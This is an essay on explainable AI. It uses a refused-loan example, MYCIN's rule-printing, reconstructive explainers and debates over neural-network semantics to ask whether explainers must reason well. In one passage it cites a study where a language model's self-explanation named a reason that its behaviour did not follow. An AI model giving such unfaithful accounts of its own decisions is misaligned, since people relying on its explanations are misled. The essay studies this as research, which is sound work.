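# Does explaining an AI system's decisions require an explainer that reasons well?

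## Explainers, explanations and what it means to reason well

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It dates back at least to the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN had a component for explaining its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Interest has grown because many current systems, especially neural networks, reach decisions through calculations too complex for anyone to find the reasons by inspecting them.

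The explainer is whatever produces an explanation, whether a person, an algorithm, another AI model, or the system that made the decision. The target system is the AI system whose decision needs explaining, and the audience is whoever receives the explanation. Researchers disagree about what the explainer must be capable of. Some hold that people can rely on an explanation only if the explainer reasons well. Others hold that a fixed procedure, a printed rule or direct access to the target system's workings can be enough, without any reasoning. Much of the disagreement depends on what "explanation" and "reasoning" mean, and a small example helps to clarify both.

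### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank's system approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least £40,000 and their debt is under £10,000. It also approves the loan, whatever the income and debt, if the applicant has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't). As a formula:

approve = (income ≥ £40,000 and debt < £10,000) or guarantor

Someone applies with an income of £30,000, a debt of £5,000 and no guarantor, and the system refuses the application. Each item of input is called a feature. With only three features, anyone can work out how each one affected the decision. The system would approve the application if the income rose to £40,000 and nothing else changed, or if the only change were adding a guarantor. It would still refuse if the only change were clearing the debt. The debt therefore made no difference to this applicant, even though it appears in the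 rule and would have counted against a richer applicant who owed £12,000.

A loan officer who has the rule and the file could explain all this. So could several other explainers, which differ in what they have access to.

The simplest explanation is a printout of the rule. It contains everything about how the system decides but nothing about the applicant, who has to match the conditions to their own case. The printout also has to show the rule that makes the decisions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanation methods work, distinguishes this rule from one fitted afterwards to imitate the decisions. The two can look identical on paper, but the fitted rule only approximates the system's decisions.

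A post hoc algorithm runs after the decision, usually without access to the system's internal workings. LIME, a widely used one, varies the applicant's details many times, records the system's outputs and fits a simple weighted formula to them. SHAP, another, compares the system's outputs for different combinations of features and gives each feature a share of the credit for the result. In their standard versions, neither needs access to the system's internal workings. How much they can reveal depends on the variations they test. If none of these raises the income to £40,000 or adds a guarantor, every output is a refusal, and the algorithm can't identify which changes would alter the decision.

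A logic solver, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements, needs the rule itself in a form it can process. It can then prove that no level of debt would have changed the outcome, without testing each level. If the system being explained is not a rule, the solver may have to work on a substitute. For example, the tool in *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (2023) takes a decision tree, which can be either the model that made the decision or a substitute fitted to that model. A proof about the substitute holds for the original only as far as the two agree.

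An outside language model can draw only on its prompt and general knowledge of how banks behave, and the prompt matters a good deal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals by seven exact rule systems, covering areas such as food assistance, public housing and computer permissions. Each model's score was the share of its explanations that cited facts that, if changed, could reverse the refusal. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest freely downloadable model tested, scored 0.97 when its prompt included the policy and 0.58 when it did not.

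The last possible explainer is the system itself. The bank's rule is a line of code and cannot explain anything unless somebody adds a reporting function. If the bank used a language model to decide, it could ask the model why, and the answer would be a self-explanation. A self-explanation may not give the real reason for a decision, even though it comes from the system that made it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that self-explanations help to predict a model's behaviour, but it also includes a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributed a prediction about someone's earnings to their occupation, then reversed the prediction when only race and marital status changed.

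### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank's letter reads "your debts were too high". This explanation is false, but it sounds right because banks do refuse people over debt, the applicant does owe money, and debt is in the rule. An applicant who believes it may spend a year paying off £5,000 only to be refused again.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Researchers already had terms for this difference when *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued for keeping the two properties separate. A faithful explanation of the refused loan states that the decision depended on low income together with the lack of a guarantor. That pair guarantees refusal whatever the debt, which makes it a sufficient reason in the language of logic-based explanation. Martens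 and colleagues give a cruder case of an unfaithful explanation from credit scoring, which cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it.

People can't reliably tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people doesn't show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked.

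The problem is worse with language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing and reward human-like answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that this makes their explanations of themselves plausible by default. Nothing in that training requires the explanations to match how the model computed its answer.

Changing the condition that an explanation cites is a better check than reading the explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) states that if an explanation is sound, the decision should change when the cited condition no longer holds. For example, an applicant refused for lack of collateral should expect a different answer after providing it. The explanation "Your debts were too high" fails this check at once, but a true explanation can fail it too. In one of Arunkumar V's cases, a family applies for US public housing with assets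 over the limit and a home it could live in, either of which alone makes it ineligible. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high but doesn't mention the home. The family reduces its assets, reapplies, and is refused again because of the home.

Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation of a large neural network simplifies it, so the explanation will not match the network on some inputs, and requiring perfect faithfulness would rule out every method. The loan example has only three features and one formula, so an explanation of it can be perfectly faithful. This makes it a convenient test, but it also means that success on it proves little about harder systems.

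An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it explains is bad. If a bank refuses credit because of a foolish threshold, a faithful explanation cites that threshold. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". An explainer that answers the second question when the applicant asked the first may give sensible financial advice that has nothing to do with the refusal.

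### A text or an activity

"Explanation" can mean the text in the letter or the work of arriving at it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, divides that work into two processes. In the cognitive process, someone infers the causes of an event and selects a few of them. In the social process, they pass on enough of this for another person to understand. The text is produced by the cognitive process and then used in the social one.

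The distinction matters because a text can come from something that did none of the reasoning behind it. The printout is an explanation in the sense of a product, and it can be accurate, but the printer inferred nothing. Similarly, Zhong treats establishing a finding and putting it into words as separate operations, so a language model can write up somebody else's finding fluently without adding any evidence of its own.

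In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models repeat an explanation with how well they produce one. They trained two credit models on about 39,000 loans with 24 features each, and used standard methods to rank the features behind individual predictions. They then gave three language models those rankings and asked them to repeat the rankings in a set format. The 3,000 answers contained one error, a feature name with "months" instead of "years". Next they gave the language models only the applicant's details and the credit model's output, and asked for the four most important features. On average, the answers shared between 6% and 23% of their features with the reference list. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give about 17%.

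The language models in that test (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are no longer the strongest, and SHAP, the reference for one of the two credit models, is itself an approximation. But the low scores are probably due more to a lack of evidence than a lack of skill. One applicant's details and one output don't determine which features a credit model relied on, and the language models could not query it. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the best score to about 52%.

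### What reasoning well covers

AI research has no agreed definition of reasoning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) discusses a survey whose definitions range from following formal rules to relying on intuition and common sense, and objects that the meaning is unclear. Below, "reasoning" means drawing conclusions from evidence or premises.

Reasoning well involves more than valid steps. McHugh (2024), in *Norms of Reasoning*, uses the example of Ken, who believes that policies that hurt motorists are bad and concludes that a carbon tax is bad. If Ken has no view on whether the tax hurts motorists, his conclusion doesn't follow. If he believes that it does but has no grounds for the belief, the step is fine but the starting point is at fault. If he ignores evidence that this tax is an exception, he makes a different mistake. McHugh's distinction between steps and starting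 points is awkward for explainers because it means that one can reason well from false beliefs. Suppose a loan officer works from an old version of the rule, with a debt limit of £4,000. The officer can infer without error from that rule that the applicant's £5,000 debt counted against them, and still be wrong about why the loan was refused.

For the loan, valid inference means deriving the refusal from the rule and the applicant's details. The applicant's income and lack of a guarantor rule out the only two routes to approval. An explainer should also test other explanations of the refusal. Debt is an obvious candidate, but the applicant's £5,000 is below the £10,000 limit. The explainer then has to judge what would have happened if the details had been different, and so find that a guarantor alone would have been enough for approval. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists whether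 changing a certain factor would have changed the decision among the questions an explanation should be able to answer. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports a stronger hypothesis from psychology, that explaining why something happened always involves explaining why something else didn't.

Some philosophers would deny that a logic solver reasons if all it does is follow rules. Paul Boghossian holds that to infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. A solver presumably doesn't take its premises to support anything. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reject Boghossian's requirement. They argue that children and animals seem to reason without any concept of support, and that if every inference needs a prior judgement that the premises support the conclusion, it is hard to see how a thinker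 could reach that judgement except by another inference. Their objections don't imply that a solver reasons, though, because they too regard inference as something a person does.

Computer scientists use the word "reasoning" more freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) defines it as the ability to make inferences and describes programs that have this ability, including one that settled an open question in algebra. The main requirement for such programs is soundness, meaning that their rules must never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use a somewhat stricter definition in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. They define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results of earlier steps, and they find the same idea in John Locke. Under this definition, recalling a stored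 answer is not reasoning, but a solver's search for the smallest set of features that settles a decision usually would be.

The broad usage suits this question better, so a solver counts as reasoning here. A refused applicant needs the conclusion to follow from the bank's rule, and it doesn't matter to them whether anything understood that it does. This usage makes "explainers must reason" easier to defend, since a simple program can now satisfy it, but the statement would be empty if every computation counted. Printing a stored rule or copying out a ranking therefore doesn't count as reasoning. LIME and SHAP come close, but they carry out a fixed calculation and leave a person to conclude from the numbers why the system refused.

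### Three claims that are easy to confuse

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) made an early version of the claim that an explainer must reason well. It argued that rules show how a system decides but not why, and that a truly explainable system would have automated reasoning built in. The claim is worth discussing only if it is about explaining decisions reliably. An explainer that doesn't reason could still guess a faithful explanation, such as "your income was too low", so refuting the claim would take an explainer that was repeatedly right without reasoning.

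The loan officer with the outdated rule counts against the claim that reasoning well is sufficient, and so does any capable explainer that lacks access to the facts. Being good at the task doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that in 4 of 20 tasks, a language model's predictions largely matched the data, but the rule it gave for them was plausible and wrong.

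The claim of degree is that better reasoning gives better explanations, other things being equal. It can be true even if the other two claims are false, and supporting it takes a different kind of evidence, a trend across many explainers. Arunkumar V reports that among 15 of the models, the score for citing facts that could reverse the refusal rose closely with a general index of capability (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical order). General capability includes much besides reasoning, so comparisons within the same model are more informative. Four models that scored between 0.40 and 0.77 with little or no written reasoning before the answer scored between 0.89 and 0.99 with more of it. The gain shrank when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

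Those models were explaining someone else's written rule, which they were given, and the score measures how useful the explanations are to the applicant as well as whether they are true. Whether a model that reasons better also explains its own decisions more accurately is a separate question, because then it has no written rule to consult.

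## The argument that an explainer must reason

People who hold that an explainer must reason well usually state only part of the case. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A faithful explanation states what the decision in fact depended on.
2. Finding out what a decision depended on takes inference.
3. Bad inference produces false explanations, and the audience can't tell them from true ones by reading them.
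4. Nobody can count on the audience to do the inference itself.
5. So people can rely on an explanation only if the explainer reasons well.

Premise 1 follows from the meaning of "faithful", and the letter in which the bank blamed the applicant's debts illustrates premise 3. Premise 4 is plausible for most refused applicants, although some can work out the reason themselves if they have the rule and their own file.

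The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and there are two ways around it. The system might record what a decision depended on while making it, so that nobody has to infer this later. Or a programmer might do the inference once, in advance, and write a procedure that gives the right answer every time. The explanation would then depend on the programmer's good reasoning, but the explainer wouldn't have to reason. The argument therefore has to assume that the explainer must work out the answer afresh for each decision. Some of the earliest programs that explained themselves didn't need to do this.

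### Printing the rules

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from experts, with numbers between 0 and 1 for how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium in a blood sample. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal, treated each unknown condition in those rules as a new goal and asked the doctor for facts along the way.

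*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, describes how MYCIN answered questions. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions, on the organism's reaction to a stain, its shape and its use of oxygen, already hold. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the next goal, which is to identify the exact organism. The doctor can also type HOW to find out how MYCIN established one of the conditions. MYCIN then prints either another rule or a reminder that the doctor supplied the fact in reply to question 11.

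All this was possible because MYCIN kept a record, called the history tree, as it ran. The tree contained each goal, the rules MYCIN had tried and, where a rule had failed, the condition responsible. Small routines, each built for one type of question, looked up the answer and filled in a template. They could also explain decisions MYCIN had not made. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the routine found the only rule that could have identified streptococcus and reported that the rule required a round organism, but this one was a rod. Scott and colleagues wrote that explaining could "simply entail printing each rule", provided that the rules adequately showed why the program had acted.

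MYCIN explained its conclusions by printing stored rules, which doesn't count as reasoning in the sense used here. It could do this because its history tree already contained what each conclusion depended on. MYCIN is therefore a counterexample to premise 2 as a general claim. Its explanations were also faithful, since the rules it printed were the ones it had used.

Even a complete record leaves some questions unanswered, though. In the same set of examples, MYCIN ranks *E. coli* as the most likely organism, with a certainty of 0.74, and bacteroides second, with 0.7. Its list of the rules supporting *E. coli* shows that the last one raised the certainty from 0.55 to 0.74. Without that rule, *E. coli* would have come second. A doctor might well want to know this before relying on the ranking, but would have had to work it out alone. MYCIN could answer five types of question about a consultation,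 but none about what would have happened if the facts or rules had been different. A simple program could answer such questions by rerunning the consultation with one thing changed, so they don't take much reasoning to answer.

The record was also incomplete. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, points out that MYCIN's explanations covered only its rules, not the parts its developers had written directly as program code, such as the part that produced lists of recommended drugs. Long chains of printed rules are also hard to follow, though MYCIN's were fairly short. HOW gave the developers little help in finding the most difficult errors, which came from rules interacting in unexpected ways.

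### What the rules left out

When William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975, he understood the words of its rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children but couldn't see why the rule was correct, as he recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this information. If a doctor asked why it had not recommended tetracycline for a six-year-old, it could show the patient's age and the rule, which set the limit at eight, but it could not explain why a child shouldn't take the drug.

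The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports that he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help students. Students remember a rule better if they know the reason for it. Experts who know the reason can also judge when to break the rule. For example, if tetracycline were the only drug likely to save a child's life, a doctor might reasonably accept the damage to the child's teeth.

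Clancey found that the order of the conditions in a rule could have a hidden purpose too. Some rules checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, because whoever wrote them assumed that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN followed the order without any record of that assumption. Other orderings had no purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so the true answer to "why did you consider this hypothesis first?" was often just that its rule had a lower number. An explainer that knew medicine well could easily come up with a more satisfying but false answer.

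Clancey says that he uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, but the tetracycline case shows why it helps to separate them when judging what his criticism proves. The rule and the child's age completely answer the question "Why did MYCIN reject tetracycline?" Answering "Why is it a good idea to reject tetracycline?" requires the facts about bones and teeth, which played no part in MYCIN's processing. The printed rule therefore explains the decision faithfully but justifies it poorly. Clancey also gives an example of a false account that helps students. They remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine suggests a bacterial infection by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose, although biological research has discredited this story.

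Justifying a rule takes more knowledge than the rule contains. Developers can store the justification too, so the explainer doesn't have to work it out. Clancey wrote a small program that did something like this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It restated the conditions of each rule as steps in the usual course of an infection, such as an organism entering the body. For a rule that linked alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

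The Explainable Expert Systems project, which Preece also describes, went further in the early 1990s. Its developers wrote down the facts of a field separately from the methods for solving problems in it. A compiler then combined the two into a working system and kept a history of the design choices, which the explainer could consult when a user asked for a justification. This approach has an advantage over writing a justification for an existing rule, because the stored reasons shaped the system. They faithfully record where its rules came from, even if the running system never refers to them.

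Later work on symbolic systems, which represent knowledge in explicit statements such as rules, continued in this direction. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) describe a progression from traces of the rules used, to explanations of the system's general strategy, to "deep" explanations that also consider what the user already knows. They warn that a modern system isn't explainable merely because it is symbolic. Some constraint solvers, which search for a solution that meets a list of requirements, use statements that people can read, but it is still hard to explain how they work.

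### Explanations built after the decision

Other researchers concluded that explaining was a problem for a separate program to solve. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that a trace of a system's steps suits the engineers who maintain the system much better than its users. They thought an effective explanation for users often has to reorganise the steps substantially and add more knowledge of the subject.

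Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning that a system followed from the "line of explanation" that the explainer constructs. The explainer takes some elements of the line of reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them. Wick notes that human experts do the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem, and when asked, they fill in the rest from sources such as textbooks. If a system's method is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer might even present a simpler method that leads to the same solution.

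An explainer of this kind clearly needs to reason, and its explanations will be poor if it reasons badly. But its explanations can be unfaithful even when it reasons well, because the system didn't use the simpler method to produce the solution. Wick and Thompson's approach therefore gives the argument limited support, since it shows that good reasoning can make an explanation clearer and better informed, but not that it makes the explanation true of the system.

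The separation is complete in RIETO, a program that Kühn and Birk (1993) describe in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*. A lathe shapes a piece of metal by rotating it against a cutting tool, and a production plan specifies the tools, speeds and order of the cuts. RIETO explains such plans without looking at any record of how the planner arrived at them. If a user asks why the plan specifies a cutting insert of size 15, RIETO searches its knowledge base for rules about insert size that apply to this workpiece and agree with the plan, then presents the most specific of those. In a sample session, it answers that a square insert of size 15 is suitable for cuts with a medium chip section, and cites a textbook.

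RIETO can explain a plan that a human expert drew up as easily as one from a computer. It gives the same explanation for the same plan, even if the expert and the computer reached it in quite different ways, so the explanation can't be a report of how either of them decided. Because the explanation doesn't depend on how the plan was made, it is useful for checking the plan. If the only relevant rules recommend a different value from the one in the plan, RIETO reports that it can't justify the plan's value and lists those rules.

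Kühn and Birk discuss whether such explanations deceive the user. They accept the objection for system developers, who need to know whether the planner used its knowledge correctly, because only a trace can show that. They argue that end users mainly want to know whether the plan is good. That seems reasonable for a lathe operator, who can use a good plan wherever it came from. But a sound argument about lending won't help a refused loan applicant if the bank's system works in some other way.

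The same approach has returned with language models. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes "Explanatory AI", which would tell a professional why a recommendation makes sense rather than how an algorithm reached it. When a system recommends changing a patient's medication, for example, a standard tool might report that age contributed +0.12 to the output and blood pressure −0.08, whereas a doctor or nurse wants an explanation in terms of the patient's condition and accepted practice. The proposal consists of design principles and mock-up screens, and draws on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. Meske and colleagues present it as a complement to methods that report how the algorithm decided, and acknowledge that keeping the explanations faithful is an open problem. A language model that knows a lot of medicine could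 write a convincing case for the change even if the system had recommended it because of an error in the patient's record.

Doran and colleagues wanted automated reasoning to provide the explanation of the decision itself. They begin by distinguishing three kinds of system:

- An opaque system gives no insight into how it gets from inputs to outputs, either because its owner keeps this secret or because inspecting it doesn't help.
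- An interpretable system allows users to study and understand the mathematics. A simple regression model is an example, because its weights show how much each feature matters. Whether a system is interpretable depends partly on the user's technical knowledge.
- A comprehensible system produces words or images along with its decision, and users can relate these to the input. It can still be opaque inside.

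They compare this with how doctors talk. A doctor tells a patient what the test results indicate without explaining how the tests work, but can take a colleague through the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis.

Doran and colleagues object that interpretable and comprehensible systems both leave the explaining to a person. Two analysts with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently, even when they look at the same weights or words. This is a version of premise 4. Their "truly explainable" system would add a reasoning engine and a knowledge base to a comprehensible one. The knowledge base would contain relationships between the concepts that the system's words stand for, and the engine would use them to deduce how the words are connected to the decision.

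In the refused loan example, suppose the bank replaces its rule with a neural network that behaves identically, and that the network outputs the word "debt" when it refuses the applicant. The knowledge base states that people with debts are more likely to miss repayments, and that banks refuse people who are likely to miss repayments. From this, the engine deduces that the bank refused the applicant because of their debt. The statements are reasonable and the deduction is sound, but the explanation is the same false one that appeared in the letter, because the engine reasoned about lending in general without considering how the network actually behaves.

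The engine would at least be consistent, which answers the complaint that analysts disagree. But if its explanation is wrong, every applicant in the same position gets the same wrong explanation. To be faithful, the engine would need terms for what the network used and a knowledge base describing how the network combined them. Doran and colleagues don't require either, although they mention research on extracting rules from neural networks. An engine that worked from extracted rules would be reasoning about the network, and its explanations would be as faithful to the network as the rules were.

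### Robots that look for lost keys

Another option is to build the deciding system itself from explicit knowledge, which removes the need to add a reasoning engine later. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) argue that a system can't really explain its actions unless it understands them. In practice, this means it should have a high-quality knowledge base that covers causes as well as correlations. They think systems that rely entirely on machine learning can't explain themselves, and they expect this to remain true of generative AI.

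They illustrate the idea with a simulation in which a man called Danny asks two robots to find the keys he lost in his apartment. One is a ground vehicle, which leads the team, and the other is a drone. Both translate Danny's request into a formal language whose terms stand for concepts rather than English words. The vehicle then puts a plan for finding lost objects on its agenda and checks the plan's three preconditions, which are knowing what kind of object to look for, what it looks like and where Danny last saw it. The vehicle knows only the first, so it asks him about the other two. It then proposes searching the apartment, and the drone agrees. They divide the search into zones and report to each other after each one.

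Meanwhile, panels on the screen show how the robots have interpreted the request, their agendas, and their "thinking", an English version of their formal reasoning. If Danny wonders why the vehicle asked where he last saw the keys, the panels show that knowing this was an unmet precondition of the plan. The explanation is faithful because the unmet precondition made the vehicle ask.

Much like MYCIN's WHY command, the panels display a record that the system produced while deciding, translated into English. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a system is easier to explain if its decisions come from explicit goals and conditions. It is weaker evidence that the explainer has to understand anything, since a display can print agendas without understanding them. The panels also can't explain how the robots move or search a space, because those parts of the system use machine learning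 rather than explicit knowledge. Danny could find out why the drone searched his living room, but not why it took a particular path around the furniture.

Reasoning does make a difference at the end of the search. When the vehicle finds the keys, it tells the drone that they are north of the couch and Danny that they are behind it. Both statements are true, and the system chooses between them by considering which the listener will find easier to use. Nirenburg and colleagues give a similar example of a doctor who could tell a tired patient that they have an iron deficiency, or that they wouldn't be so tired if they hadn't stopped taking their supplement. To choose well, the doctor has to infer something about the patient. These examples support the view that communicating an explanation requires reasoning, but that is a different task from finding out what a decision depended on.

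### Whether a neural network can reverse its steps

Walid Saba, in an essay for Communications of the ACM, argues that the difficulty with neural networks is permanent. He describes explanation as "inference in reverse": to justify a decision, one goes back through the steps that led to it. He thinks that a neural network's steps can't be reversed, and sets out the argument like this:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics, meaning an account of what the parts of the system stand for.
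2. There can be no semantics unless one can take a combination apart again and recover its components.
3. Neural networks combine numbers in a way that nobody can reverse.
4. So nobody can explain a neural network's decisions.

The opening premise comes from Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*. They started from a puzzle about explanations such as "if your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan". To find an explanation of this kind, a program looks for the smallest change to the input that produces a different output. In symbols, if the system f gives the output y for the input x, the program looks for the input x′ that

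minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ and y′ ≠ y,

where d measures how different the two inputs are and y′ is the output that the program is aiming for. Researchers had already been using the same calculation for another purpose. Applied to an image, it can produce an adversarial example, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but that the network confidently puts in the wrong category. The calculation gives a helpful explanation for the loan and a baffling one for the image.

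Browne and Swift reject two possible reasons why adversarial examples don't explain a network's decisions. The first is that adversarial examples make tiny changes to many pixels, while a good explanation changes only a few things. But researchers have also produced adversarial examples by changing a single pixel, and these explain no more than the others. The second is that the altered images could never occur in reality, but some of them still fool a network after being printed and photographed. Browne and Swift conclude that a good explanation differs from an adversarial example because it changes features that people understand. People know what a higher income is, but a slightly brighter pixel means nothing to them. To explain a network that works on pixels, they argue, researchers would have to find out what its internal features represent, or else "concede defeat".

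Saba recommends conceding defeat, and uses a single artificial neuron to show why. The neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It multiplies them by the weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and, if the sum is positive, passes it on unchanged. Suppose that the output is 0.87. Infinitely many combinations could have produced it, including these:

| x₁ | w₁ | x₂ | w₂ | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
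| 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.87 |

He is right that nobody can tell from the output alone which row is correct. But an explainer with access to the network can also use the weights and the inputs to each neuron. Training fixes the weights, which are stored in a file, and the network computes the inputs as it runs, so a program can save them. If the saved values are those in the first row, then the first input contributed 0.50 and the second contributed 0.37. The explainer doesn't have to work out these contributions from their sum.

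Symbolic systems need records for the same reason. When the bank's rule approves an application, the output doesn't show whether a guarantor made the difference or what the applicant's income was. A doctor couldn't have reconstructed MYCIN's steps from the name of a bacterium, so the program's developers gave it a history tree. Saba says symbolic systems are different because one has access to a structure that shows how the components were put together. But a neural network has such a structure too, in its layout and weights. His third premise is therefore true of an explainer that sees only the output, but it doesn't distinguish neural networks from symbolic systems.

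His conclusion is also too strong for networks whose inputs mean something to people. If a neural network refuses a loan at an income of £30,000 and approves it at £45,000 with everything else the same, anyone who can run the network can find this out without interpreting its neurons. Browne and Swift accept explanations of this sort. They tell the applicant something about what the decision depended on, although, as Saba objects, they don't show how the algorithm works.

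The more serious difficulty is knowing what the recorded numbers mean. MYCIN's record was easy to read because experts had written the rules in medical terms. The record of a neural network might show that a neuron deep inside it had the value 0.87 because two other neurons contributed 0.50 and 0.37. That is a complete account of the calculation, but it contains nothing that a person would recognise. Following the numbers back to the input leads only to pixels. The record is also enormous. Browne and Swift mention a language model from 2020 with 17 billion adjustable numbers, and many later models are much larger.

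Saba points out that single neurons often don't represent anything recognisable, and that representing something like a cat's whiskers usually takes a group of them. This makes the meanings harder, but not impossible, to find. On Browne and Swift's view, whether an internal feature means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it occurs with whiskers, and the correlation doesn't have to be perfect. A feature can have this kind of meaning without anyone decomposing a sum, so their view also casts doubt on Saba's second premise.

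Finding such a match does take inference. A researcher could show the network many pictures with and without whiskers and see when the internal feature becomes active. The result might mislead if, for instance, the feature responds to fur and most of the pictures with whiskers also contain fur. Even a correct label wouldn't show that the feature affected a particular decision. To test that, the researcher would have to change the feature's value while the network processed the picture and see whether the output changed.

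Premise 2 of the original argument is therefore more convincing for neural networks than it was for MYCIN. A program can record what a network calculated without any inference, but someone or something has to infer what the calculation was about, and researchers now give some of this work to language models. They may not have to repeat the work for every decision, because once a researcher has tested a label, a program can store it and look it up, much as MYCIN looked up its rules. But a label that fits the test pictures may not fit the next one.

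## Explaining a decision by its reasons or by its causes

So far, explaining a decision has meant stating what it depended on. A person's decision can depend both on what they consider reasons for it and on other causes. Suppose a loan officer rejects an application late on a Friday because the applicant's income seems too low to cover the repayments, but also because she is tired and a refusal takes less paperwork. Her decision depended on both, since she might have approved the same application on Monday morning. But she considered only the low income a reason to refuse.

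A causal explanation states what made the decision occur, which can include the officer's tiredness. A reason explanation leaves the tiredness out because it states only what counted in favour of the decision from the decider's point of view. Philosophers call these considerations motivating reasons, and contrast them with normative reasons, which are facts that do favour an action. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who eats spinach in the false belief that it is a good source of iron. A faithful reason explanation would cite that belief, because it is the person's motivating reason even though it is wrong. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, mention a government that passed a tax on sugary drinks because legislators owned shares in bottled-water companies, but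 could defend it as a way to reduce child obesity. Reducing child obesity is a good reason for the tax, but it did not motivate the legislators.

Reasons can also be causes. In an example from *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), someone raises an arm in a committee meeting because they intend to vote yes. The intention makes the difference to whether the arm goes up, so citing it gives a cause in mental rather than physical terms. The dispute about AI is whether anything like an intention causes a system's decisions, and what an explainer would have to do to find it.

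### Treating a system as a rational agent

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, even if it doesn't describe how the network calculates. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. The design stance uses what its parts are for, as when people consult a diagram of a chainsaw instead of calculating the forces between its atoms. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

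Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from the flow of electrons, or from millions of lines of code, would take an enormous amount of work. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then list its 20 or 30 legal moves, rank them and expect it to play one of the best four. The same assumptions let us explain the move afterwards by saying that the computer moved its knight because that was better than the alternatives.

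Zerilli uses a machine's "belief" to mean whatever plays the same role in predicting its behaviour as a belief plays in predicting a person's, and he doesn't think that machines literally have beliefs. He thinks an explanation should be brief, because people can't use an exhaustive one. If a council banned tall buildings, residents would learn more from a sentence about protecting local recreation areas than from scans of the council members' brains. He also thinks an explanation should let people predict what the system will do with new inputs much better than they could by guessing. Otherwise, there is little reason to think that the factors it cites influenced the decision.

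Zerilli applies this to a neural network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The details of a case serve as the network's beliefs about the prisoner, and the patterns it learned in training serve as its general beliefs. One of these might be that an offender over 21 whose offence rates more than 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. Given a few such beliefs, anyone can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 will get a low score. A short list of beliefs may be enough. He cites research on a risk tool with 137 variables, whose results the researchers could largely predict from age and number of previous convictions.

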